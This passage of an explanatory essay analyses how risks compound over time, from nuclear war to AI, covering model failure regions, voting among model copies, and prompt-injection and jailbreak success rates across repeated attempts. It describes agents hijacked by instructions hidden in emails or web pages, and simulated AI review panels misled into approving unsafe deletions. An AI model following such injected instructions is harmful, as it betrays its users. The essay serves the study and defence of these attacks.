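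Linked crises lower the total risk over a century if the average yearly risk is held fixed, but they can raise it if they add to the number of tense years. Suppose calm years carry no risk, tense years carry 10%, and one year in ten is tense, so the average yearly risk is 1%. If tense years are scattered at random, the century risk is 63%. If they come in whole decades, and each decade has a one-in-ten chance of being tense, the century risk is 49%, because about a third of centuries contain no tense decade. But crises that lead to other crises also increase the number of tense years. If this doubles the chance of a tense decade to one in five, the century risk rises to 75%. Compounding the average yearly risk therefore gives too high a total if the average already includes the knock-on crises, and can give one that is far too low if it leaves them out.

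Near misses can reduce later risk by prompting fixes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles because the Air Force had swapped out their conventional ones in response to the crisis. On the same day, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The following year, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. If such a fix works, compounding the rate from before the near miss overstates the later risk.

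Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which presents the survey by Williams and colleagues, describes another possible way to lower the risk. In a "failsafe review", a nuclear-armed state would look systematically for ways it could launch by accident. The experts thought such reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 10%. A single 20% cut would reduce a yearly risk of 1% to 0.8%, and the century risk from 63% to 55%.

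Long periods of peace can raise the hazard rate if people stop making repairs because nothing has gone wrong. In 2008 Hellman described a common belief that deterrence had kept the peace for 63 years and so should be left alone.

| Yearly risk of war | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Constant, equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% | 17% | 47% | 82% |
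| 1% on average, all of it in tense decades | 13% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1% at first, falling by 2% of its value each year | 15% | 35% | 39% |

Over twenty years the four assumptions give fairly similar answers. Over a thousand years, they disagree about whether war is nearly certain.

### State risks and transition risks

Some dangers don't have a meaningful yearly rate. The Effective Altruism Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds of risk, a distinction Toby Ord's *The Precipice* also discusses. A **state risk** comes from being in some condition, and its total grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A **transition risk**, or step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its total doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Crossing a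 minefield is a transition risk if the danger depends on how many steps you take and not on how slowly you take them.

If a transition carries a one-time risk q and a state carries a yearly risk h, the chance of at least one disaster over T years that include the transition is

**1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)ᵀ**,

provided the two risks are independent. Waiting raises T, but may also give people time to lower q. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this trade-off to advanced AI, where a delay means longer exposure to other risks. As an invented example, suppose other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year until advanced AI arrives and, if all goes well, ends them. Suppose also that the transition would carry a 10% risk today, and that research lowers this by 2% of its value each year. The best delay is then about 37 years, when the transition risk has fallen to a little under 5%.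 The total risk is 8.2%, against 10% for going ahead at once.

According to the EA Forum entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones transition risks. The entry concludes that most existential risk probably comes from transitions, since human-made risks are thought to be much larger. Nuclear war is an exception, because people made the weapons but the danger lasts as long as the weapons do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* has a separate category for human-made state risks.

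### Will the dangerous period end?

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. This view is called the *time of perils* hypothesis. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges it in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk.

If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected future is only four centuries long. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth a tenth of a century of human life, because survivors still face a 20% risk in each later century. If the 20% risk lasts only two centuries and then falls to 0.01% a century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value drops back to a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not survive long enough to reach safety. The benefit can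 therefore be astronomically large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low.

Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. People think the present is dangerous because technology is powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. He considers three reasons why the risk might fall anyway:

- **Humanity may grow wiser.** Thorstad finds this short on detail. Even if all nations acted as one, he argues, the largest ones would have at most about twenty times more reason to reduce existential risk, which is far less than the hypothesis needs.
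- **Richer societies may spend more on safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model blames consumption for the danger, while most pessimists blame technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at the Earth.
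- **People may settle other planets.** This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk at one in ten thousand over the next century, against one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who is more optimistic. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to protect civilisation against biological threats, local production to help it recover from disruption, aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and advanced technology to keep treaties in force for billions of years. Thorstad's paper leaves a large part of this case unanswered, because it sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils as raising too many questions for one paper.

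Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, instead argues that the hypothesis needn't be probable, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes can dominate an expected value. With Thorstad's figures, if we give a 1% probability to the scenario worth 160 centuries and 99% to a constant 20% risk, the cut is worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times its value under the constant risk alone. Thorstad has since objected that an implausible claim needs extensive argument before it deserves even a small but significant probability. The disagreement is now mostly about whether 1% is too high.

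A commenter on Chappell's post worried that a very long future requires absurd confidence about the risk in each distant century. He withdrew the objection after finding that the risk in century N need only fall as 1/N. The chance of surviving N centuries is then also about 1/N, so the expected length of the future is infinite.

But the sum grows extremely slowly. If we stop counting after a million centuries, the expected length is only about 14 centuries. If the risk in each century is a tenth as large, it is about 260,000 centuries. So within any realistic time limit, whether the expected future is astronomically long depends heavily on how low the risk is, as well as on whether it keeps falling.

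### Is AI a transition, a state or a series of trials?

The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. On this view, the danger lies in creating the first systems powerful enough to take control, and creating them safely would largely remove it. A 10% risk at the transition would then remain 10% however long the systems ran, as with a SketchyBot whose values are fixed when it is switched on. If running the systems also carried a 0.1% risk every year, the total risk would be 19% over a century and 67% over a thousand years.

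*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists weak oversight, competitive deployment and dependence on AI among the possible mechanisms of severe harm. All three could persist after a successful transition. The paper also warns that we can't generally multiply the chances of avoiding different disasters, because the disasters may overlap or share causes.

A transition to advanced AI may also involve many generations of models. If ten successive generations each have an independent 5% chance of being dangerously flawed, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is. If all the risk comes from a single flaw in the shared training method, the total is 5%. If half of each generation's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from flaws of its own, the total is about 25%. When each generation's risk is independent, the number of generations matters more than the number of years, so releasing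 the same ten models more slowly doesn't reduce the total unless developers use the time to make them safer.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether methods for making AI safe fail independently or together. The same question applies to successive generations of AI, because developers who reuse a method may also reuse its weaknesses. If they find a flaw in one generation and repair it before training the next, the later risk is lower. But a shared flaw that is harmless in a weak model may become dangerous in a stronger one. The hazard rate then rises from one generation to the next, so nine safe generations may provide little evidence that the tenth will be safe.

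*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. A *decisive* catastrophe comes from a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* one comes from smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover. The accumulative kind is closer to a state risk, but its yearly rate needn't be constant, because each year's damage can make the next year more dangerous. If we compounded an early year's risk over a century, we could greatly underestimate the total.

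## Why can a system with good aims fail afresh on each new question?

If developers get through the transition safely and build an AI system whose aims are exactly right, bad aims add no risk, however long the system runs. But the system can still make mistakes, and Rohin Shah used this to explain why he doubted that risk compounds only when chance is involved.

Shah imagined a machine-learning system that someone had "magically" trained to want whatever you think would make it aligned, but that was still vulnerable to *adversarial inputs*, on which a learned system fails even though it does well on ordinary ones. In his example, an ordinary user runs into these inputs by accident, though the term usually suggests an attacker who searches for them. He supposed that they made up 1% of the questions he might ask, a figure he admitted was far too high. He had no idea what the space of adversarial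 inputs looked like, so he thought two different questions had roughly independent chances of being adversarial. The probability of at least one failure would then compound with the number of questions.

If a system has an independent 1% chance of failing on each question, the chance of at least one failure in n questions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This reaches 50% at 69 questions, 63% at 100 and 99% at 459. The system itself can be deterministic. It fails on a fixed set of inputs, its *failure region*, and the only uncertainty is whether the next question falls inside it. Unlike a SketchyBot with fixed values, this system faces a new unknown with each question.

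Most of these failures would do little harm. Using this argument to estimate the risk of catastrophe requires knowing the fraction of inputs that lead to catastrophe, which could be far below 1%. But even if that fraction is one in a billion, a service that answers a billion independent questions a day has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such input within a day.

### Does ignorance make the questions independent?

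Suppose questions are drawn at random from the system's *operational profile*, the probability distribution of its inputs in real use. Each question then has the same chance of landing in the failure region, whatever the region's shape and whatever questions came before. If we know the region's size, failures on different questions are independent, even if nobody knows where the region is.

Shah instead relied on his ignorance of the region, and people do choose their questions rather than draw them at random. If the questions are chosen in advance, not knowing where the region is gives each one the same 1% chance of failure. Whether failures on different questions are independent depends on the shape you expect the region to have.

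Suppose 10,000 possible questions are arranged in a circle, with similar questions next to each other, and the system fails on one unbroken block of 100. Three people each ask 100 questions without knowing where the block is. The first asks 100 neighbouring questions and has only a 2% chance of hitting the block, because the questions are so close together that they will probably all miss it. The second asks every hundredth question and is certain to hit the block exactly once. The third picks questions at random and has the 63% chance that Shah's reasoning gives.

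If the system instead failed on 100 questions scattered randomly around the circle, all three would face a risk of about 63%. So Shah's conclusion follows if "no clue" means that failures on neighbouring questions are independent, which is a substantial assumption about how learned systems fail.

His conclusion also holds only if the size of the region is known. If the adversarial fraction is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the system still has a 1% chance of failing on the first question, but its risk over 100 questions is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43%. That risk never rises above 50%, however many questions follow. After 100 good answers, the probability that the fraction is 2% drops from 50% to about 12%. An unknown monthly rate for SketchyBot has the same effect, which remains even if we don't know where the bad questions lie.

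Users also differ. Suppose one user in ten works in a field where 10% of questions are adversarial, and the other users ask none. The average across users is still 1%. A randomly chosen user who asks 100 questions has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but if 100 randomly chosen users ask one question each, there is a 63% chance that at least one sees a failure. A company could therefore be right to compound the 1% across its customers, even though each customer would be wrong to compound it across their own questions.

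### Questions that resemble one another

Repeating the same question is the clearest exception to independence. A deterministic system that gets it right once will get it right every time, so a 1% risk of failure on one attempt is still 1% over a hundred. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeated question may get a different answer, but the attempts still aren't independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, describes the same model making the same systematic mistakes on the same prompt, whatever the random seed.

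The best early evidence on questions that are nearly the same comes from ordinary software. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Paul Ammann of programs that students had written to process radar tracks. Ammann and Knight took programs with known faults, varied two input numbers across a fine grid while holding the others fixed, and marked where the output was wrong. The failure regions were solid at the resolution they used, meaning that the program failed at every grid point inside the boundary.

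The regions also differed enormously in size. A grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough for one fault, while another needed steps of a millionth, on inputs that ranged from −40 to 40. A small change to a failing input would easily move it out of the second region but might well leave it inside the first. The regions are two-dimensional slices through spaces of 18 and 30 dimensions, and the programs were conventional software rather than language models, so we can't infer the shape of a chatbot's failure region from them. They do show that a fixed program can fail on whole neighbourhoods of similar inputs.

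Real-world inputs often move gradually through such a neighbourhood. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe inputs as following a path that eventually enters a failure region and stays there for a while. They trace this explanation of clustered failures to Ammann and Knight and to Peter Bishop. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions could lead a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. Lorenzo Strigini gave other reasons for clusters, including increasingly demanding surroundings and a first failure that corrupts the program's internal state. A conversation with a chatbot probably follows a path too, since each message tends to stay close to the subject of the one before.

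Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, use a simple model in which the chance of failure depends only on whether the previous run failed. Write a for the chance that a success is followed by a failure, and s for the chance that a failure is followed by another. The long-run share of runs that fail is then

**a/(a + 1 − s)**.

Suppose that 1% of all queries fail and that s, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure, is 90%, so a run of failures lasts ten queries on average. Then a, the chance that a success is followed by a failure, must be about 0.1%. If we start watching at an arbitrary moment, the chance of at least one failure in 100 queries is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − a)⁹⁹, or about 10%, compared with 63% if failures were independent. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

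Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi nevertheless warn that assuming independence is too *optimistic* when failures cluster. Their conclusion differs because they hold a, the chance of failing after a success, fixed. If a stays at 1% and s, the chance of failing after a failure, rises from 1% to 90%, the share of runs that fail rises from 1% to 9%, and the average gap between failures shrinks from 100 runs to 11. After a success, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs stays at 63%, because s only matters once a failure has happened. An operator who has counted failures across all queries therefore overestimates the chance of at least one failure by assuming independence. One who has measured how often a failure follows a success gets that chance right but underestimates the number of failures.

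### Christiano's two problems

A 1% failure rate could mean that the system fails on 1% of questions every time, or that it fails on every question 1% of the time. If someone asks 100 different questions drawn at random, the number of failures won't show which kind of system it is. If they instead ask one randomly chosen question 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for the first system and 63% for the second. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treated the two as separate problems that need separate remedies.

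*Reliability amplification* uses a system that usually behaves well to build one that fails much less often. *Security amplification* makes it harder to find the inputs on which a system behaves badly.

Christiano needed reliability amplification because he hoped to build strong systems by combining many weaker ones. If ten agents each have an independent 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad agent can spoil the result, the combined system fails almost 10% of the time. Combining ten of these systems raises the failure rate to 63%. A few more rounds would make failure practically certain unless the rate were reduced after each one.

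He proposed a kind of vote in which three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each marks the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each agent has a small independent chance ε of being bad, the probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε², which is tiny. When only one is bad, the outcome depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal.

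Two good agents may not be able to outvote a bad one. Christiano gave the example of 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. If each agent picks an answer at random and the good agents cannot coordinate, the bad answer looks like any other, and no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two could also persuade them. If the task takes many steps, each agent may have a private plan, so choosing one agent's first move can leave the group dependent on that agent for the rest.

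For security, Christiano preferred to measure how hard it is to find a bad input rather than what fraction of inputs is bad, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. The fraction is still the right measure for Shah's accidental user, and reducing it helps a great deal. If it falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of questions needed for an even chance of failure rises from 69 to 693. Three tenfold reductions from 1% raise that number to about 69,000.

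Christiano suggested doing this by breaking each input into pieces, so that no copy of the system sees the whole. For example, an agent might fail whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If separate copies handle the separate words and pass on only an abstract account of what they mean, it may be that no copy ever reads the phrase. He later added that the method can't work without a starting system that is already fairly secure, and that it was meant to remove weaknesses copied from people, not those introduced by training.

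The two remedies support each other. In a very long computation, a dangerous phrase may appear by accident in one copy's work even if nobody can force it to appear. Christiano hoped reliability amplification would deal with these accidental failures, as long as they didn't affect most of the copies at once.

### A vote of three copies

Take the simplest kind of vote. Three copies of a system answer a yes-or-no question, the majority wins, and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

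3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%,

or about one time in 3,400. Over 100 questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer falls from 63% to 3%.

For this to work, each copy must have the same 1% chance of error on *every* question. Suppose instead that a copy's chance q of getting a question wrong varies from question to question. If the copies attempt a question independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is smaller than q when q is between 0 and one half, and larger when q is between one half and 1. If every copy always gets a certain question wrong, q = 1 and the vote is always wrong on that question.

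| Where a copy's 1% error rate comes from | One copy | Three copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of error on every question | 1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Half from chance, half from questions that defeat every copy | 1% | 0.51% | 0.5% |
| 1% of questions defeat every copy | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% of questions defeat each copy 80% of the time | 1% | 1.12% | 1.25% |

In the last row, the vote makes the system worse. A commenter on Christiano's proposal raised this worry, which is why he defined a good agent as one that behaves well on all inputs. Handling inputs that reliably defeat a good agent is the task of security amplification. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), with many samples from one model, the vote's accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. More samples remove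 random variation in the vote but can't change which answer the model is most likely to give.

Voting can work extremely well when errors are mostly noise. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks and just over a million moves. Each call to the model proposed one move, and the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is wrong once in a thousand times and there is only one wrong alternative, this rule picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. The run finished without an error. In an earlier check, they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times.

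Even so, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs of confused reasoning. If the model had given the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time on a single move, the wrong answer would have reached the three-vote lead first 77% of the time, and the million-step run would probably have failed.

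People often summarise this kind of dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the copies always err together. For two copies with the same error rate p, the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the chance that both are wrong as

**p² + ρp(1 − p)**.

With p at 1% and ρ at 0.3, both copies are wrong 0.31% of the time, about thirty times as often as if they were independent. With three copies, the correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, because all three could fail together more or less often at the same correlation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that predict market movements, therefore assumes that the copies' common accuracy varies according to a Beta distribution, as we did for SketchyBot's monthly rate. On that assumption, a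 vote of three at ρ = 0.3 is wrong 0.63% of the time, so voting removes only about a third of the errors instead of nearly all of them. In the study's own data, the correlation was 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single voter would have been. A majority of independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### Do different models fail on different questions?

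Models from different companies can still fail on the same questions, so using them in place of copies of one model, which share everything, has so far been a disappointing remedy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. If the models had failed independently, then even if each were wrong half the time, all 67 would fail together only about once in 10²⁰ problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate for such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

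Chen describes the pattern with a simple mixture. All models fail on the same fraction π of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then π + (1 − π)αᵐ. Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change π. A vote cannot select an answer that no model gave, so no way of combining the models could raise accuracy on these problems above 94.8%.

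The measured overlap also depends on the question format. When Chen gave models 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, there were 10 that no model got right. With enough models, one will often pick the right option by luck, which makes shared failure look rarer than it is.

Voting also does badly if models tend to make the same mistakes. When wrong answers are spread across several options, the right answer can get the most votes without a majority. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

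One way to express the loss is as the number of independent voters a panel is equivalent to. For N voters with correlation ρ, the usual formula is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). In an example from *Model Capability Dominates*, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, judging the relation between pairs of sentences, provided about as much information as two independent judges.

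Combining different models can help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for their differences gave fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks, although on the one with the largest improvement they also left more questions unanswered. Chen found a gain of about three percentage points from mixing three models of similar quality instead of sampling the best one three times. When the models differed in quality, three-model votes did worse on average than their best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

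Gorbett and colleagues explain why lowering the correlation between models' errors may do so little to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered this correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from the p² term, which shrinks only if the models become more accurate.

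### Giving the copies different inputs

Another remedy is to keep the system and vary its input. Ammann and Knight proposed running several copies of one program on slightly different versions of the same input and taking a vote. In their radar example, they could move each point a tiny distance in a random direction, since radar readings are imprecise anyway. If the failure region is small, some of the altered inputs should fall outside it.

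They tested a variant that needs only one copy of the program. If a check finds a wrong answer, the program alters the input and tries again. If p is the chance that the original input fails, and Q is the chance that an altered version of a failing input also fails, then the chance that the original attempt and all n retries fail is p times the average of Qⁿ. They found that larger changes to the input avoided the failure more often, and that Q varied widely from one fault to another.

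That variation limits what retries can achieve. If Q is 0.5 for every fault, three retries leave 12.5% of the original failures. If Q is 0.1 for half the faults and 0.9 for the other half, the average is still 0.5, but three retries leave 36.5%, nearly all from the larger regions. The method also requires a check that can recognise a wrong answer, and such a check is hard to find for the questions people most want an advanced AI system to answer.

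With a language model, the natural equivalent is to reword the question, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid odd failures that a particular wording sets off. A paraphrase won't help if the information in the question is false. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies this problem in panels of AI reviewers that authorise changes to computer systems. In one example, a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using a database, and the reviewers must decide whether to delete it. If three reviewers all rely on that service, their votes rest on a single source of evidence.

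He and Yu simulated three-member panels that needed two approvals to go ahead, and counted how often the panels approved an unsafe change.

| Panel in the simulation | No fault | Fault in a source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 0.7% | 6.7% |

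If a shared fault affected one decision in a hundred, the panel in the top row would approve about 1.2% of unsafe changes, and more than four-fifths of those approvals would come from the faulty cases. If the tests happened to include no faulty cases, the measured approval rate for unsafe changes would be 0.2%.

All of these figures are simulated. He and Yu programmed each reviewer to fail with a set probability once a fault reached it, independently of the others, so the results mostly follow from those assumptions. The "different models" were only different labels, so the table can't show whether real models from different companies would be misled by the same false report. He and Yu also wrote 120 test tasks to answer that question, but they report no results from real models. In the 80 tasks that propose an unsafe change, one source is corrupted and two are truthful.

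For one type of fault, He and Yu calculate that a single misled reviewer approves the unsafe change 94% of the time, a majority of three 99%, and a majority of seven 99.96%. As in the last row of the voting table, each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Requiring all three reviewers to agree lowers unsafe approvals to 74% with shared evidence and to 0.1% with separate evidence. Separate evidence also makes the fault easier to notice, because the simulated reviewers disagreed in 91% of cases, compared with 26% when they shared a source. An operator could treat disagreement as a reason to check the sources before counting the votes.

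## What changes when someone is searching for a failure?

Shah's user meets adversarial inputs by accident during ordinary use. An attacker has no reason to follow the system's operational profile, and will choose inputs that ordinary users almost never send, learn from each refusal, and keep using whatever works. If a system fails on one ordinary input in a billion, accidental failures will be rare, but an attacker may find one of those inputs in an afternoon.

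Deliberately searching for a failure causes two problems for the simple formula. The chance of failure per trial, p, now depends on the attacker as well as the system, because a skilled attacker succeeds more often than an unskilled one. The attempts may also affect one another, since what an attacker learns from the first forty can make the forty-first more likely to succeed.

Most public measurements concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though its user had given it.

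### One attempt and many

The security firm Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and reruns the most effective ones against new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for a model Anthropic released in November 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred.

If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, after ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 99%, after a hundred. The formula is fairly close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. A hundred real attempts were about as likely to produce a success as 21 independent ones would have been.

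By July 2026 Claude models were doing so well on this test that Anthropic had replaced it with a newer one from Gray Swan, which builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Anthropic published results for one and fifteen attempts in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on abilities and safety tests issued with the model. In September it published results on an enlarged version of the test in the card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column of the table shows the result expected if attempts were independent, with a range where rounding of the one-attempt figure makes a noticeable difference.

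| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (enlarged test) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (enlarged test) | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |
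| Claude Fable 5.1 (enlarged test) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |

The measured figure is below the prediction in every row but the last. For Opus 5 on the smaller test, compounding the one-attempt rate of 0.2% gives about 3%, compared with a measured 2.0%. But if the true one-attempt rate was 0.15%, the prediction is only slightly above the measured figure.

Fable 5.1's results seem to match independence almost exactly. Anthropic reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, which compounds to 1.0% over fifteen independent attempts. But five successes are too few to show much about dependence. Even if all five had occurred in one of the test's 37 scenarios, and the runs were spread evenly across scenarios, the fifteen-attempt figure would have been about 0.9%. When attacks rarely succeed, fifteen attempts are too few to reveal clustering.

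### Easy scenarios and nearly immune ones

The formula overshoots because the one-attempt rate is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty, and a scenario that has withstood many attempts is probably one of the hard ones. SketchyBot's unknown monthly rate has the same effect.

A simple mixture reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose that 37% of scenarios are immune to every attack in the test, and that each attempt in the other 63% succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The average success rate is then 4.7% at one attempt, 34.0% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Differences in difficulty are therefore enough to explain the shortfall, although three published figures are too few to show whether the scenarios really fall into two groups.

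Results for individual scenarios are more direct evidence. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, which is 15 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the scenarios. Instead, all 15 came from a single scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%.

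The pattern was milder in coding tasks. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. We would expect 27 broken scenarios if the attempts were independent.

The type of task can matter as much as the particular scenario. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, a level that independent attempts with the same 17.8% success rate would have reached by the eighth.

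None of this protects a company whose attackers can spread their attempts over many targets. Single attempts at a hundred randomly chosen scenarios compound, as do single questions from a hundred different users, so an average success rate of 4.7% per attempt becomes about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If differences in difficulty explain the shortfall, researchers should be able to measure them in a short test and predict the result of a long one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* with *jailbreaks*, attacks in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer out of a model. They used 159 harmful requests and all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges of success.

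They assumed that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution across requests. The share of requests that survive n attempts then falls roughly as n⁻ᵃ, as SketchyBot's chance of survival did. Write Aₙ for the share of requests that attackers have broken within n attempts. The prediction for a larger number N is

**1 − (1 − Aₙ) × (n/N)ᵃ**.

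For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000.

With 100 attempts per request as data, the Beta method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. In one case, the Beta method predicted 74.3% and the baseline predicted 63.4%, while the true figure was 75.2%.

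The baseline applied the independence formula to each request separately, using that request's observed success rate. Its predictions were too low in eleven of the twelve combinations and correct in the other. They were too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, and the formula then predicts no successes in any number of attempts. If the true rate is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The same formula can therefore overestimate the risk when an analyst uses one average rate for every request, as in the table above, and underestimate it when the analyst relies too heavily on each request's short record.

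Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another at a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so ranking them on one attempt would have put the wrong method first for an attacker who can keep trying.

Their forecast depends on conditions staying the same. The value of *a* is specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and the two models are small by current standards. More importantly, the method assumes that attempts at the same request are independent once that request's success rate is fixed. An attacker who improves over successive attempts breaks that assumption, and the real curve could then rise well above the forecast.

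Even without learning, a forecast depends on the scenarios where no attack has succeeded yet. For Opus 4.5, the two-group mixture predicts 63% at a thousand attempts, the same as at a hundred, because under that model every remaining scenario is immune. A power law drawn through the measured figures for ten and a hundred attempts predicts about 79% at a thousand. Telling the two models apart would take many more attempts at the remaining scenarios.

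Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks, and that a model built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart might do better. Even if Schneier is right, particular scenarios may be immune, for example because the agent lacks permission to do what the attacker wants.

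### Learning between attempts

When each case has a fixed failure rate but the rates differ between cases, the hazard rate for the whole group falls over time. Learning pushes the hazard rate up, because an attacker may learn something from each refusal about what to try next.

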